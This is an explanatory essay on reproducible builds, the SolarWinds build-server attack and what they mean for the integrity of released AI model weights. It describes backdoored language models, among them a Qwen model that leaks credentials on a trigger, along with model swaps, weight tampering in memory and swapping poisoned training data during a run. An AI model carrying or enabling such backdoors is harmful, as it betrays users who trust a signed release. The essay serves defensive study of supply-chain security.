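# Reproducible builds and the SolarWinds attack as precedents for the integrity of released AI models

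## Source, build and release in software and in AI

Reproducible builds let anyone compile a program's source code and check that the result matches the publisher's file bit for bit. Reproducible Builds, the project that promotes the practice, describes it as an independently verifiable path from source to binary code. The best-known example of the kind of tampering this check can catch is the attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. In 2020 the company shipped signed updates containing a backdoor (hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger and that normal use does not reveal), because attackers had changed the code during compilation. Developers of AI models face a related problem, since they too put many inputs through a long automated process and release files that nobody can read. How much of the software defence applies to AI models depends on how similar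 their production is to the software process, which is easier to follow.

### From source code to a download

A small program that counts the words in a text file, here called tally, can be written in about forty lines of C, a common programming language. Those lines are the source code, which other programmers can read. One line, for example, adds 1 to a counter each time a word ends. A processor cannot run that line directly, so a program called a compiler has to translate it into machine instructions. On most desktop computers, "add 1" can become the three bytes 83 C0 01. The whole of tally becomes thousands of such bytes.

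According to *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in a Google book on secure systems, most organisations get from the forty lines to a running program in four steps: they check the code in, build it, test it and deploy it. Checking in means handing the source to a version control system, which keeps every version of every file. Before the system accepts a change, a second person reads it. This review catches mistakes and prevents any employee from putting code into the product alone.

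Next, a build server fetches the reviewed version and runs the compiler. A build is the process that turns source code into the files users run, and an artifact is a file that the build produces and the publisher ships. The build usually also needs dependencies, such as libraries written by other people. The programmer could do all this on a laptop, but Spradlin and colleagues advise against it because engineers pick the wrong version by accident or include unreviewed changes, and an intruder on the laptop can overwrite the result. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the company's internal process, in which builds run in a locked-down environment, apart from the employees who request them.

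The server then computes a hash of the artifact, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from tens of thousands of packages, keeps hashes of everything it builds. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) shows Debian's record for black, a tool that formats Python code. The record lists a package of 111,096 bytes and its hash, computed with an older method, which begins 14bfd301.

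The last step is to add a digital signature, which shows that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. The publisher of tally has a secret number, called a private key, and gives out a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone who downloads tally can hash the file again and use the public key to check that the signature was made from that hash with the matching private key. If a stranger has swapped the file on the download site, the check fails.

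### Between the reviewed source and the artifact

Suppose that someone with control of the build server adds an instruction to the program during the build that sends a copy of every text file to an outside address. The source in version control stays clean, so the reviewer finds no trace of the instruction. The server hashes and signs the altered artifact as usual, and the user's check passes because the signature covers the file as it stood at signing. None of these steps proves that the artifact was built from the reviewed source.

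Lamb and Zacchiroli's central argument for reproducible builds is that users of free software can inspect the source, which ought to protect them, but almost all of them run files that someone else has compiled. An attacker can tamper with those files by breaking into the build server, coercing an engineer, or taking control of an engineer's machine without the engineer's knowledge.

Inspecting the artifact more closely is of limited help. Tests will show that tally counts words correctly, because the added instruction doesn't affect the counting. An expert can work out what the machine instructions do, but Spradlin and colleagues call that prohibitively expensive when an investigator could read the source instead, and reading the source helps only if it is the source the artifact was built from. A locked-down build server reduces the opportunities for an attack, but everyone downstream has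 to trust the server. Spradlin and colleagues acknowledge that their basic checks assume all the parts of the build system are secure.

Reproducible builds let people avoid relying on one server. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if any party who starts from the same source code, build environment and build instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical artifact. A rebuilder is a party other than the publisher who repeats the build and compares the results. If the rebuilder's hash for tally differs from the published one, something happened in one of the two builds that the source does not explain. The rebuilder needs access to the source to make this check.

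### How developers make a model

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, a sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), describes a model as a pairing of code and weights. A person can read the code, but the weights are too numerous to read. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about seven billion of them. At two bytes each, they fill about 14 gigabytes, more than 100,000 times the size of the package for black.

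A training program sets these weights automatically, usually starting from random values. The model predicts what comes next in a passage of text, and the program measures how far the prediction is from the real continuation (the loss). The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. It also saves the weights at intervals, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. If a machine fails, training resumes from the last checkpoint, so a checkpoint is both an output of one stretch of training and an input to the next.

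Developers train large models in phases. Pretraining on general text gives a model its command of language and most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

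Before release, developers often quantize the model, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. A simple method picks a step size *s*, replaces each weight *w* with the whole number nearest to *w*/*s*, and multiplies by *s* again when the model runs. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.4173 becomes 42, and the model computes with 0.42. At four bits per weight, the 14 gigabytes shrink to about 3.5. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) covers a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections even though it does its tasks as well as before. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore look too confident when they say that the lost precision is too small to make the model mispredict. Even if the model's behavior doesn't change, the quantized file has a different hash, so an approval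 of the original does not automatically extend to it.

### Training as a kind of build

In October 2023 Google's security team set the two processes side by side in a blog post. A training process, the team argued, is a build, because it transforms input data into output data, and the training data is a dependency of that build. Written as functions, the two look like this:

`artifact = build(source code, dependencies, compiler, settings)`

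`weights = train(training code, data, starting weights, settings)`

Engineers already used the word "build" broadly, which makes it easier to apply to AI. Spradlin and colleagues define a build as any transformation of input artifacts into output artifacts. Under that definition, dataset cleaning, post-training and quantization are all builds, and a released model is the result of a chain of builds, each of which uses the previous one's output.

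The Google team argued that careful software users already ask the right questions: who published the software and whether they worked safely, what source code and dependencies went into it, and whether someone could have interfered during the build or replaced the file after publication. For a model, the user asks about training code instead of source code, datasets instead of libraries, and training time instead of build time. *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, makes the same substitution in a standard diagram of attacks on software. It changes "Build" to "Train" and the package registry to a model hub (a site where developers share models), and keeps all eight points of attack in the same places.

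| Software | AI model |
|---|---|
| People write and review source code | Developers write training code and choose settings |
| Libraries and other dependencies | Datasets, earlier models, training frameworks |
| Build on a build server | Pretraining and post-training on a computing cluster |
| Program package | File of weights, often quantized |
| Tests | Evaluations |
| Package registry or download site | Model hub or the developer's own storage |
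| User installs and runs the program | Servers load the weights and answer users |

*AIBoMGen* (2026) builds on the idea with a training platform that records the model, dataset and training parameters of each job and issues a signed record with the results. Someone who later receives the files can hash them and compare the hashes with that record.

The first two rows of the table do not show the biggest difference between software and AI, which is how much of the input people have reviewed. SLSA's *Build*, the glossary of a specification that grew out of Google's internal controls, defines source as an artifact that people directly wrote or reviewed, and it traces an artifact's history back only to that point. Training code fits this definition, but a dataset mostly does not, because people wrote much of the text for other purposes and no reviewer has read it with the model in mind. Chaudhuri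 and colleagues concede that it may be infeasible for people to review the data with high confidence after each change. Even a perfect rebuild of a model would therefore lead back largely to material that no reviewer has vouched for, whereas a rebuild of tally leads back to forty lines that someone has read.

The same white paper lists other places where AI practice falls short of software practice. Engineers clean, copy and extend datasets without giving the result a new version number. A training run often consists of improvised steps across several systems, with no central file listing them all. Because runs are long and expensive, many training libraries let engineers add new data or code to a run already in progress. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that reproducible builds are much harder for models than for ordinary software, and differences in how chips round numbers add to the difficulty.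 Most of the problems they list, though, are record-keeping habits that a developer could change.

### The served model and the approved model

The integrity of a released model depends on whether the model that answers users is the one the developer approved and whether only approved inputs went into it.

Neither part of the question can be answered unless "approved" is clearly defined. This is easy for the weights, because whoever signs off the release can record the file's hash. The inputs require a list of the datasets, code, settings and starting weights, each in a fixed version. A developer whose datasets change without new version numbers has no such list to check against.

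A model can pass on one part and fail on the other. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a model swap attack, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate weights. Users then reach the wrong model even if the developer's training run was flawless. An attacker may not need to change the stored file. In October 2026, Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reported that the security firm Eclypsium had altered weights in the memory of a running Nvidia machine in under a minute, given access to a chip that helps run the server and with certain protections off. The other failure happens earlier, for example if an insider adds examples to the post-training data after the review. If the final weights are then approved, the developer records their hash and every server runs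 exactly that file, so comparing hashes cannot reveal the added examples.

Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. They distinguish it from confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping the service running). A thief who copies the weights breaches confidentiality but not integrity, because the model that users receive is unchanged.

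Integrity is also separate from safety. A model can be exactly what its developer approved, made from the approved inputs, and still be dangerous. Ordinary software has many examples of this, such as Log4j, a Java component that programs use to keep logs. One of its features, added for innocent reasons, let an attacker take over a remote machine by typing a short text into a web form. Nobody had tampered with Log4j, and anyone who rebuilt it would have got a matching hash and the same flaw.

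The mistake is easier to make with models because a valid signature looks like an endorsement. Help Net Security describes how ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the model encountered its trigger inside a coding tool, it leaked the project's credentials. If the company had signed that version and released it under its own name, users could have confirmed that their copy matched ProjectDiscovery's model exactly, even though it contained the backdoor.

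Good behaviour does not show that a file is untampered either, because a backdoored model behaves well until the trigger appears, and no tester can try every possible input. The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper states: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." It recommends establishing where a model came from before testing it, and listing an unsigned model as an open risk. The order matters because a safety test applies to one particular set of weights, and if users get a different set, the results describe a model they are not using.

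## How the SolarWinds attackers changed the code during compilation

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that lets an IT department monitor every server, firewall and printer on its network from one screen. Orion needs access to nearly everything on the network to do this, which makes it a very good place for spies to hide malware. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds shipped Orion updates containing a backdoor that investigators named SUNBURST. A second piece of malware, SUNSPOT, ran on SolarWinds' build server and inserted the backdoor into the updates.

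NPR's *A 'Worst Nightmare' Cyberattack*, based on dozens of interviews, reports that the White House blames Russian intelligence and that Russia denies involvement. MITRE's *SUNSPOT* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, attributes the SUNSPOT tool to the hacking group APT29.

### From first access to the first backdoored release

SolarWinds has never established exactly when or how the attackers got in. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, gave the date in the company's timeline as 4 September. Four months later, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported that the attackers had stolen login details and had access to the company's development systems for at least nine months before a trial run in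 October 2019, which means since about January 2019 or earlier. The company thinks they may have got in through an unknown flaw in another firm's product, by guessing passwords, or through a trick such as a phishing email.

The attackers used the time to study the company, reading the email of certain employees and moving files that SolarWinds believes contained source code. They needed this preparation because the later stages of the attack required detailed knowledge of how Orion was put together.

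The attackers used a trial run to test whether a change made inside SolarWinds would come out in a signed release. ReversingLabs, a security company that examined the shipped files, found the evidence in an Orion library compiled on 10 October 2019. The library contained an empty class (a named container for code) that later held the backdoor. Adam Meyers, who led the investigation at the security firm CrowdStrike, told NPR about a harmless piece of code that he traced back to 12 September. It only reported whether the computer had a 32-bit or a 64-bit processor. Nobody noticed the test code when SolarWinds sent it to customers in its October update.

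The attackers then went quiet for about five months. The copy of SUNSPOT that investigators recovered is timestamped 20 February 2020, and SolarWinds describes it as an updated version of the injection tool. The first known library with the working backdoor dates from 24 March, and ReversingLabs lists others from 21 April and 11 May. In June the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems. Later releases did not contain the backdoor, but customers who had installed the affected ones still had it. SolarWinds learned of the backdoor on 12 December 2020, almost nine months after the first backdoored build.

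### What SUNSPOT did on the build server

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis from January 2021, gives the fullest account of the tool. CrowdStrike found the program on a SolarWinds build server under the name taskhostsvc.exe, which resembles the name of an ordinary Windows component. The attackers had set it to start whenever the server started. It then gave itself a debugging privilege that allowed it to read other programs' memory.

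SUNSPOT checked the running programs every second for MsBuild.exe, Microsoft's build tool, which runs when a developer or a server compiles a project. The short interval mattered because SUNSPOT had to act before the compiler read the source files.

SUNSPOT checked whether MsBuild.exe was building Orion, because the tool can build any number of products and SolarWinds sold more than 70 others. When SUNSPOT detected the tool running, it read the launch command from memory and compared the project location in that command with the location of Orion's source. If the two didn't match, SUNSPOT did not change the build.

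If they matched, SUNSPOT prepared to replace one source file, InventoryManager.cs, with an encrypted copy it carried that included the code for SUNBURST. It first compared the hash of the file on the server with the hash of the version the attackers had worked from. If a SolarWinds developer had edited the file in the meantime, the hashes would have differed and SUNSPOT would have skipped the build. An outdated replacement might have clashed with the rest of Orion and caused an error, and a developer investigating it might have found the intruders. SUNSPOT also checked the hash of the decrypted replacement, so that a failed decryption could not fill the source file with garbage.

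After both checks passed, SUNSPOT backed up the genuine file, wrote the replacement under a temporary name and then renamed it InventoryManager.cs. The compiler read it along with the rest of Orion's source. When MsBuild.exe finished, SUNSPOT restored the genuine file and deleted the backup, so the folder again contained exactly the code that SolarWinds' developers had written.

CrowdStrike describes several other precautions against discovery by the developers. The attackers surrounded their additions with instructions that switched off compiler warnings about untidy code, because an unfamiliar warning in the build log might have made someone curious. They also designed SUNSPOT so that, on a particular signal, it would finish any swap in progress before exiting, because killing it halfway could have left the source tree half-altered. SUNSPOT kept an encrypted log of its errors in a file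 that looked like a log from VMware, a common brand of virtual machine software.

The attackers' malware, SUNSPOT, replaced part of the source code after SolarWinds had finished checking it and before the compiler used it. The compiler was unaltered and correctly translated the file it received. An attacker with the same control over a training cluster could try to substitute a poisoned copy of a data file while the training program reads it, then restore the original when the job ends. Hashing the stored dataset afterward would not reveal the change.

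Such a swap is hard to reconstruct from the finished product. Working from the shipped files alone, ReversingLabs showed that SolarWinds' normal build process had compiled the backdoor. SolarWinds' system had signed the library within a minute of compiling it, and an outside server had confirmed the signing time. That left the attackers too little time to take the finished library apart, add their code and adjust all the dates to match. But ReversingLabs could not tell whether the attackers had changed the source repository or only the copy on the build machine, because compilation preserves no evidence of that. During the investigation inside SolarWinds, CrowdStrike found SUNSPOT, and SolarWinds established that the attackers had not modified the repository.

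### Why the existing checks passed

Together, SolarWinds and its customers had most of the safeguards that a careful software user would ask about. The backdoor got past all of them, in most cases because the safeguard checked something other than the code the compiler read.

The SUNBURST code was never in version control, so no one reviewing the source saw it. Meyers told NPR that the attackers knew companies like SolarWinds typically audit their code before a build starts, so they made the swap afterwards. They also disguised the code in case someone inspected the finished library. They named the main class OrionImprovementBusinessLayer, after a genuine part of Orion, and ReversingLabs found that several of their functions copied the names and general purpose of functions elsewhere in the product.

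Version control records who changed each file and when, so it is a good tool for finding an insider who tampers with the product. SUNSPOT changed only the working copy on the build server, so the repository history had no entry for the change. Comparing the working copy with the repository after the build would not have revealed the change either, because SUNSPOT had already restored the genuine file. The comparison would have had to happen as the compiler read the file, on a machine that the attackers controlled.

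Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* describes a backdoor of almost 4,000 lines that ran alongside one of Orion's routine background tasks without changing or interrupting it. Orion worked as well as before, so a test of its features would have given the right results.

A test for suspicious behaviour would also have had trouble detecting SUNBURST, because it became active only under certain conditions. It did nothing until 12 to 14 days after the date on its file. It stayed inactive on any machine whose network name contained "solarwinds" or looked like the name of a test network, and on machines running certain security analysis tools. It also looked up one of SolarWinds' own internet addresses and stopped if the result was not the expected one, as could happen in an isolated laboratory. A tester who met all these conditions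 would still have had to notice an unfamiliar address in the network traffic.

SolarWinds' system signed the first backdoored library on 24 March 2020, as FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) documents. The attackers did not need to steal the private key, because the signing step accepted whatever the build server produced. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), the company's chief executive told a Senate committee that code-signing practices "have proven to be inadequate". The cryptography itself did not fail, but his criticism is fair if it concerns signing as the only protection for a release.

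SolarWinds' signature on the altered update was genuine, so it passed customers' checks. Comparing hashes with another customer would not have exposed the change, since everyone who downloaded a given update received the same altered file. The signature also helped the attackers, because security software tends to trust signed programs. Microsoft notes that it made it easier for the backdoor to perform privileged actions and avoid notice.

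The only way left for customers to detect the attack was to monitor their networks, but SUNBURST disguised its messages as Orion Improvement Program traffic, which Orion normally produced, and hid the attackers' commands in replies that looked like ordinary technical data. According to NPR, the US government's detection system, Einstein, detected only known threats and did not scan software updates.

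ReversingLabs argues that automatically comparing what each compiled version can do could also have exposed the attack. A backdoored library from May 2020 could list running programs, change user privileges and restart the computer, which the October 2019 version could not. A mature product rarely needs such abilities suddenly, and someone at SolarWinds could have asked who had requested them. The argument is plausible, although ReversingLabs develops products of this kind and already knew which file to look at when it made the comparison. Ordinary updates also add abilities, so someone would have had to investigate the changes that the comparison flagged. Rebuilding Orion independently from the untouched repository would have been a more direct test, but it required source code that SolarWinds kept secret.

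### How many customers received the update

In December 2020, SolarWinds told the American financial regulator that it had written to about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed an affected version. *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (Paganini, 2020) quotes the filing. The 18,000 figure became the best-known number from the attack, and people often mistake it for the number of customers hacked. SolarWinds complained in May 2021 that news reports had made this mistake, and explained that the figure came from download records. By then the company put the number of customers hacked at fewer than 100.

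The two figures are so far apart partly because some customers downloaded the update but never installed it. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. This was a normal way to run Orion, which doesn't need the internet to work. SolarWinds estimated that only a very small proportion of the servers that were online had exchanged messages with the attackers' command server, based on a sample of DNS data (records of computers looking up internet addresses).

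Most of the remaining difference came from the attackers' choices. Each copy of SUNBURST encoded the name of its victim's network in the internet address it looked up, so the attackers could see which organisation they had reached. They then replied with an instruction to make contact or shut down for good, depending on whether the organisation interested them. NPR's list of victims includes Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, as well as the Treasury, Justice and Energy departments and the Pentagon.

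SolarWinds has an obvious interest in a low number, and its sample allows only an estimate. In spring 2021, Ramakrishna gave NPR a slightly higher figure of about 100 companies and about a dozen government agencies. But the company says its figure agrees with estimates from the US government and outside researchers, and the head of the firm that discovered the backdoor also spoke of dozens of breached organisations and thousands of vulnerable ones.

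The smaller number is the better measure of the espionage, but the larger one matters more for the integrity of the software, because every customer who installed one of these updates was running code that SolarWinds had never approved. Most of them escaped the espionage because the attackers weren't interested in them or couldn't reach them. Ramakrishna told the Senate that the attack affected only three versions of Orion, so three releases were enough to get unapproved code into thousands of organisations.

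### How FireEye found the intrusion

Several organisations came close to finding the backdoor before it was discovered. Wired's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* reports that Justice Department investigators suspected hackers had entered one of the department's servers through a flaw in SolarWinds' software. They contacted the company and named a file they thought was involved. SolarWinds' engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code, and after some weeks the two sides stopped talking. If the engineers were searching the source repository, they could not have found the backdoor, because the copy of the file there was clean.

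In July 2020 Steven Adair of Volexity, a security company, traced suspicious activity on a client's computers to what he thought might be a bad SolarWinds update. He told NPR that he had too little evidence to report it, so he cleaned up the client's systems and moved on. On 29 September an Orion server at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, looked up an address belonging to the attackers. Six days later the company's defences blocked a malicious program that had arrived through the same route. The company isolated the server and told SolarWinds, but believed that no one else was affected. Ramakrishna told NPR that Palo Alto Networks and SolarWinds worked together for three months without recognising a supply chain attack.

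FireEye, an American security firm that the attackers had also broken into, finally discovered the attack. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told Congress in February 2021 that the discovery began in late November with an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone (*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, 2021). The firm's network sent login codes to employees' phones, so whoever held the new phone could log in as that employee. People often register new phones, and Mandia told Dark Reading that the alert had the lowest severity, zero (*FireEye's Mandia*). A member of the security team still called the employee, who had not registered the phone.

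More than 100 FireEye employees then worked on the case almost around the clock. On 8 December the company announced that a state-sponsored attacker had broken in and accessed the tools FireEye used to test its customers' security. It still did not know how the attackers had first got in. After following nearly every other lead, the investigators examined one of the firm's SolarWinds servers. They decompiled the entire Orion platform, turning its machine instructions back into something close to readable source code, and found SUNBURST. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

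Inspecting the artifact did eventually reveal the backdoor, but only when a specialist firm had a break-in to explain and had run out of other explanations. This fits Spradlin and colleagues' warning that such analysis is prohibitively expensive as a routine check. Nobody was examining SolarWinds' build process when the investigation started, and CrowdStrike identified SUNSPOT only after FireEye had found the backdoor it inserted. The backdoor might have stayed hidden for considerably longer if the attackers had not broken into a security company where an employee followed up a minor alert.

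### Other attacks on the build stage

Other companies signed and shipped intruders' code both before and after SolarWinds did. In 2017 an official release of CCleaner, a popular clean-up program for Windows, carried malware under its maker's valid signature after intruders had reached the company's build environment. In 2023 attackers compromised the systems on which 3CX, a maker of business phone software, built its desktop app for Windows and macOS. They had entered 3CX through a tampered program from another software company, which an employee had installed. NotPetya, the destructive attack that paralysed multinational companies in 2017, also began with tainted software, although it is unclear from NPR's account whether the attackers interfered with a build. Meyers told NPR that SUNSPOT's makers could have reconfigured it for any number of products besides Orion. CrowdStrike found that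 it could replace several files at once, although the recovered copy replaced only one.

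## How a software build is made to give the same file every time

If someone outside SolarWinds had rebuilt Orion from the clean repository, the result would not have contained SUNBURST, and its hash would have differed from the published one. But the hashes would have differed even without an attack. Orion's libraries contained the time when SolarWinds' server compiled them, which helped ReversingLabs date the backdoored versions, and a rebuild would have contained a different time. Developers have to remove harmless differences like this before a mismatched hash can be evidence of tampering.

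### The definition, part by part

Reproducible Builds defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the publisher's source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified artifacts bit for bit.

The build uses one exact version of the source code, usually a particular revision in version control or an archive of the files. Sometimes the commit identifier, the label that version control gives each change, also affects the resulting file. According to the documentation of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, building identical code under a different identifier produces a different binary.

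The build environment is the set of tools, versions and settings that can affect the result. Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* explains that different compilers can't be expected to produce the same bytes, because each new version may translate the same source better. The rebuilder therefore has to use the publisher's compiler version and build instructions, including the compiler options for tally.

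Publishers decide which features of the build environment must match, and the Reproducible Builds project advises them to keep the list short. If a publisher listed everything down to the name of the build folder, only someone who copied that machine exactly could repeat the build. Under Lamb and Zacchiroli's stricter definition, a build is reproducible only if the same source code and dependencies always produce identical bits, whatever the environment.

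The words "any party" matter because a publisher who builds twice on one server and gets the same file has shown only that the server is consistent. SUNSPOT could have inserted the same backdoor both times. The "specified artifacts" are the files the publisher names as the product, such as a program package. They normally exclude by-products such as build logs.

Bit-by-bit identity is the hardest part to achieve. At a 2016 meeting, contributors to Reproducible Builds agreed that comparing plain checksums (hashes) has to be enough, without a special program that ignores some differences. Users would have to trust whoever decided what such a program ignored, and Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025) point out in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* that one changed bit can be enough for an attack. On most desktop processors, for example, the instructions "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal"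 can be the bytes 74 and 75, which differ by one bit. Changing that bit in a password check could make the program accept every wrong password.

A build can meet the definition and still be compromised. If the specified compiler contains a backdoor, everyone who rebuilds the software with it may get the same bad file.

### Why honest builds differ

Lamb and Zacchiroli write that builds of the same source code differ because information from the build machine gets into the output file or because the build performs steps in a random order.

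Dates are the most common reason that two builds of the same source code differ. Programmers like to display the build date, tools that generate manuals print it on the page, and archive formats store a modification time for every file. Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps* recommends leaving the date out wherever possible. A version number is a better way to tell which version someone has, since anyone can compile ten-year-old source code today.

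Compilers also often write the build folder's location into the program's error messages and debugging information, so Anna's copy of tally mentions /home/anna/tally.c and Ben's mentions /home/ben/tally.c. The Reproducible Builds project worked with the developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, on options that replace the full path with a shorter one that is the same everywhere. Archives can also record which user owned each file. Telling the archiving tool to write a fixed owner removes this difference.

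Builds can also differ because the operating system may list the files in a folder in any order. The build of PikePDF, a library for handling PDF files, joined its parts in whatever order they were listed, so the finished library varied. Sorting the names solves this if everyone sorts them the same way. The sort order can depend on the locale, a computer's language and region setting. An English locale typically puts apple.c before Zebra.c, while the plainest setting puts capital letters first. *Lots of progress for Debian's reproducible builds* (Edge, 2015) describes how Debian sets the locale and sorts the names before packing the files.

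Compiling files in parallel can also change the result. A build server may compile eight files at a time, and if it adds each one to the artifact as soon as it is ready, a momentary delay changes their order. The build can still run in parallel if it puts the finished parts in a fixed order at the end. Some programming languages also list the entries of certain tables in an arbitrary order, and sorting the entries helps there too.

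Some tools add random identifiers. In February 2026, Reproducible Builds (2026) reported that a test version of GNOME Clocks, an alarm-clock program, was no longer reproducible because its newly generated sound files differed in their serial numbers and checksums. The developer who noticed the problem fixed it by switching to another audio converter. If a build needs random numbers, developers can give the generator a fixed seed, or starting value, so that it produces the same sequence every time. Unused space in a file can also vary between builds, because it can contain whatever was in the computer's memory, so developers can fill it with zeros.

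A rebuilder can't reproduce a signature embedded in the artifact, because that requires the publisher's private key. Sharing the key would let the rebuilder sign anything in the publisher's name. Publishers can avoid the problem by keeping the signature in a separate file, so that the rebuilder can compare its artifact with the publisher's unsigned one.

Developers have to make some of these repairs in each affected program. Others belong in the build tools, where one change can repair thousands of programs at once.

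### SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, .buildinfo and diffoscope

Some file formats require a date, so builds can't always leave it out. For these cases the project created SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, an environment variable (a named value that programs can read when they start). The specification by Reproducible Builds (2015) defines it as a number of seconds since the start of 1970 in universal time. The number must depend only on the source code and should normally be the time of the last change to that code. Build tools write this time wherever they would otherwise write the current time.

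Tools must also handle the dates on files that the build creates. They replace any date later than SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH with that value and leave earlier dates alone, which is called clamping. This works because developers finished editing the source before that time and every build happens after it.

Debian takes the value from the newest entry in a package's changelog, and projects that use the version control system Git can take it from the latest commit. According to Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH*, GCC has supported the variable since version 7 and Clang, another major compiler, since version 16. Some tool developers objected that the variable makes their programs report a false time. The project replied that users can already set their computer's clock to any date. But changing the clock would not be a reliable substitute, because a long build reaches its last steps at a slightly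 different time on each run. Another workaround, a library that reports a false time to the build, caused problems when Tor Browser's build compiled files in parallel.

A rebuilder also needs to know which environment to recreate. Debian records it in a .buildinfo file, which gives the version of the source, the exact version of every package the build depended on, and the hashes of the results. For the Python tool black, the packages include GCC 10.2.0 and Python 3.8.2. The rebuilder installs the listed versions, repeats the build and compares the new hashes with the recorded ones. Debian hosted more than 20 million of these files in 2021.

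Differing hashes don't show why two builds differ. The project's tool diffoscope looks for the cause by unpacking both artifacts, including nested archives, converting the contents to readable text where it can, and showing the differences side by side. In an example from Lamb and Zacchiroli, a generated file had the same entries in a different order each time. The output pointed to a missing sort, but an engineer still had to work out whether to fix that package or CMake, the build tool that many other packages also used.

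### One date in tally

Suppose that tally prints a line about itself when a user asks for its version. The source contains this instruction:

`printf("tally 1.0, built on %s\n", __DATE__);`

The compiler replaces `__DATE__` with the current date. The publisher compiles tally on 12 March 2026, and a rebuilder compiles the same source a day later with the same compiler and options. The publisher's file contains "Mar 12 2026" and the rebuilder's contains "Mar 13 2026". Computers store the characters 2 and 3 as numbers that differ in one bit, so if nothing else has varied, the two files differ only in that bit.

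SHA-256 is designed so that two files differing by a single bit have hashes that look unrelated. For example, the hash of the text "hello world" begins b94d27b9. Capitalizing the h changes one bit, and the hash then begins 64ec88ca. If the hashes don't match, someone who rebuilds the software cannot tell from them alone whether the publisher's file has one different digit or 4,000 extra lines of spyware.

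The rebuilder runs diffoscope on the two files, and the relevant part of its output looks like this:

```
- tally 1.0, built on Mar 12 2026
+ tally 1.0, built on Mar 13 2026
```

The publisher could delete the date. To keep it, both parties set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to the time of the last edit. If that was noon on 9 March in universal time, the value is 1773057600. When they compile tally again, GCC writes 9 March into both programs, whatever day they compile it. The two files are identical bit for bit, so their hashes match.

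Suppose an intruder on the publisher's server adds the instruction that sends away users' text files. Before the repair, the rebuilder would have seen a mismatch even without the intruder, because the dates differed. After the repair, an untampered build matches, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate, and diffoscope shows the added code without also listing a difference in dates.

Nearly all the differences that developers remove are accidents of this kind, but a malicious change could pass for one if they were left in. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a set of conference slides, Levsen (2026) lists the common causes as timestamps, build paths and "all the rest", and adds that there might be backdoors among them. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi conclude that trusting software that does not reproduce is unjustified, because nobody can distinguish harmless variation from an alteration. That is a little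 too strong, since running diffoscope on tally quickly settled the question. In a large program, however, someone might have to explain thousands of differences at every release, and an attacker could make a change look like one of them. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi give three examples of how to hide data in the varying output of a tool that prepares programs for quantum computers.

### From Bitcoin to Debian

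The first projects to take reproducible builds seriously had everyone build the software inside the same standard virtual machine. Bitcoin's developers did this with a tool called Gitian, and Tor Browser's developers adopted the approach in 2013. Both groups had good reason to worry about their build servers, since a backdoored Bitcoin wallet can steal money and a backdoored Tor Browser can expose people who depend on anonymity. Lamb and Zacchiroli acknowledge the appeal of such sealed environments but find that they slow builds down and limit developers' choice of tools. Most of these environments also don't eliminate differences caused by randomness and parallelism. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to fix the programs and tools instead.

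Debian's developers set out to make a whole operating system build reproducibly. They first met to discuss it at DebConf13, their 2013 conference. Edge reports that by January 2015 more than 80 percent of Debian's packages built reproducibly, but only with experimental versions of the build tools. Levsen's figures put Debian 9 at 93.2 percent, short of the full reproducibility Edge had thought possible for that release.

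To find the remaining problems, Debian built every package twice under conditions as different as possible. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe more than 30 variations. The second build ran with its clock 18 months ahead, under another machine name, in another language and on another version of the kernel, and a special file system reversed the order of the files. These tests also revealed ordinary bugs, such as programs that could not be built under the future date because they contained a security certificate that would have expired by then.

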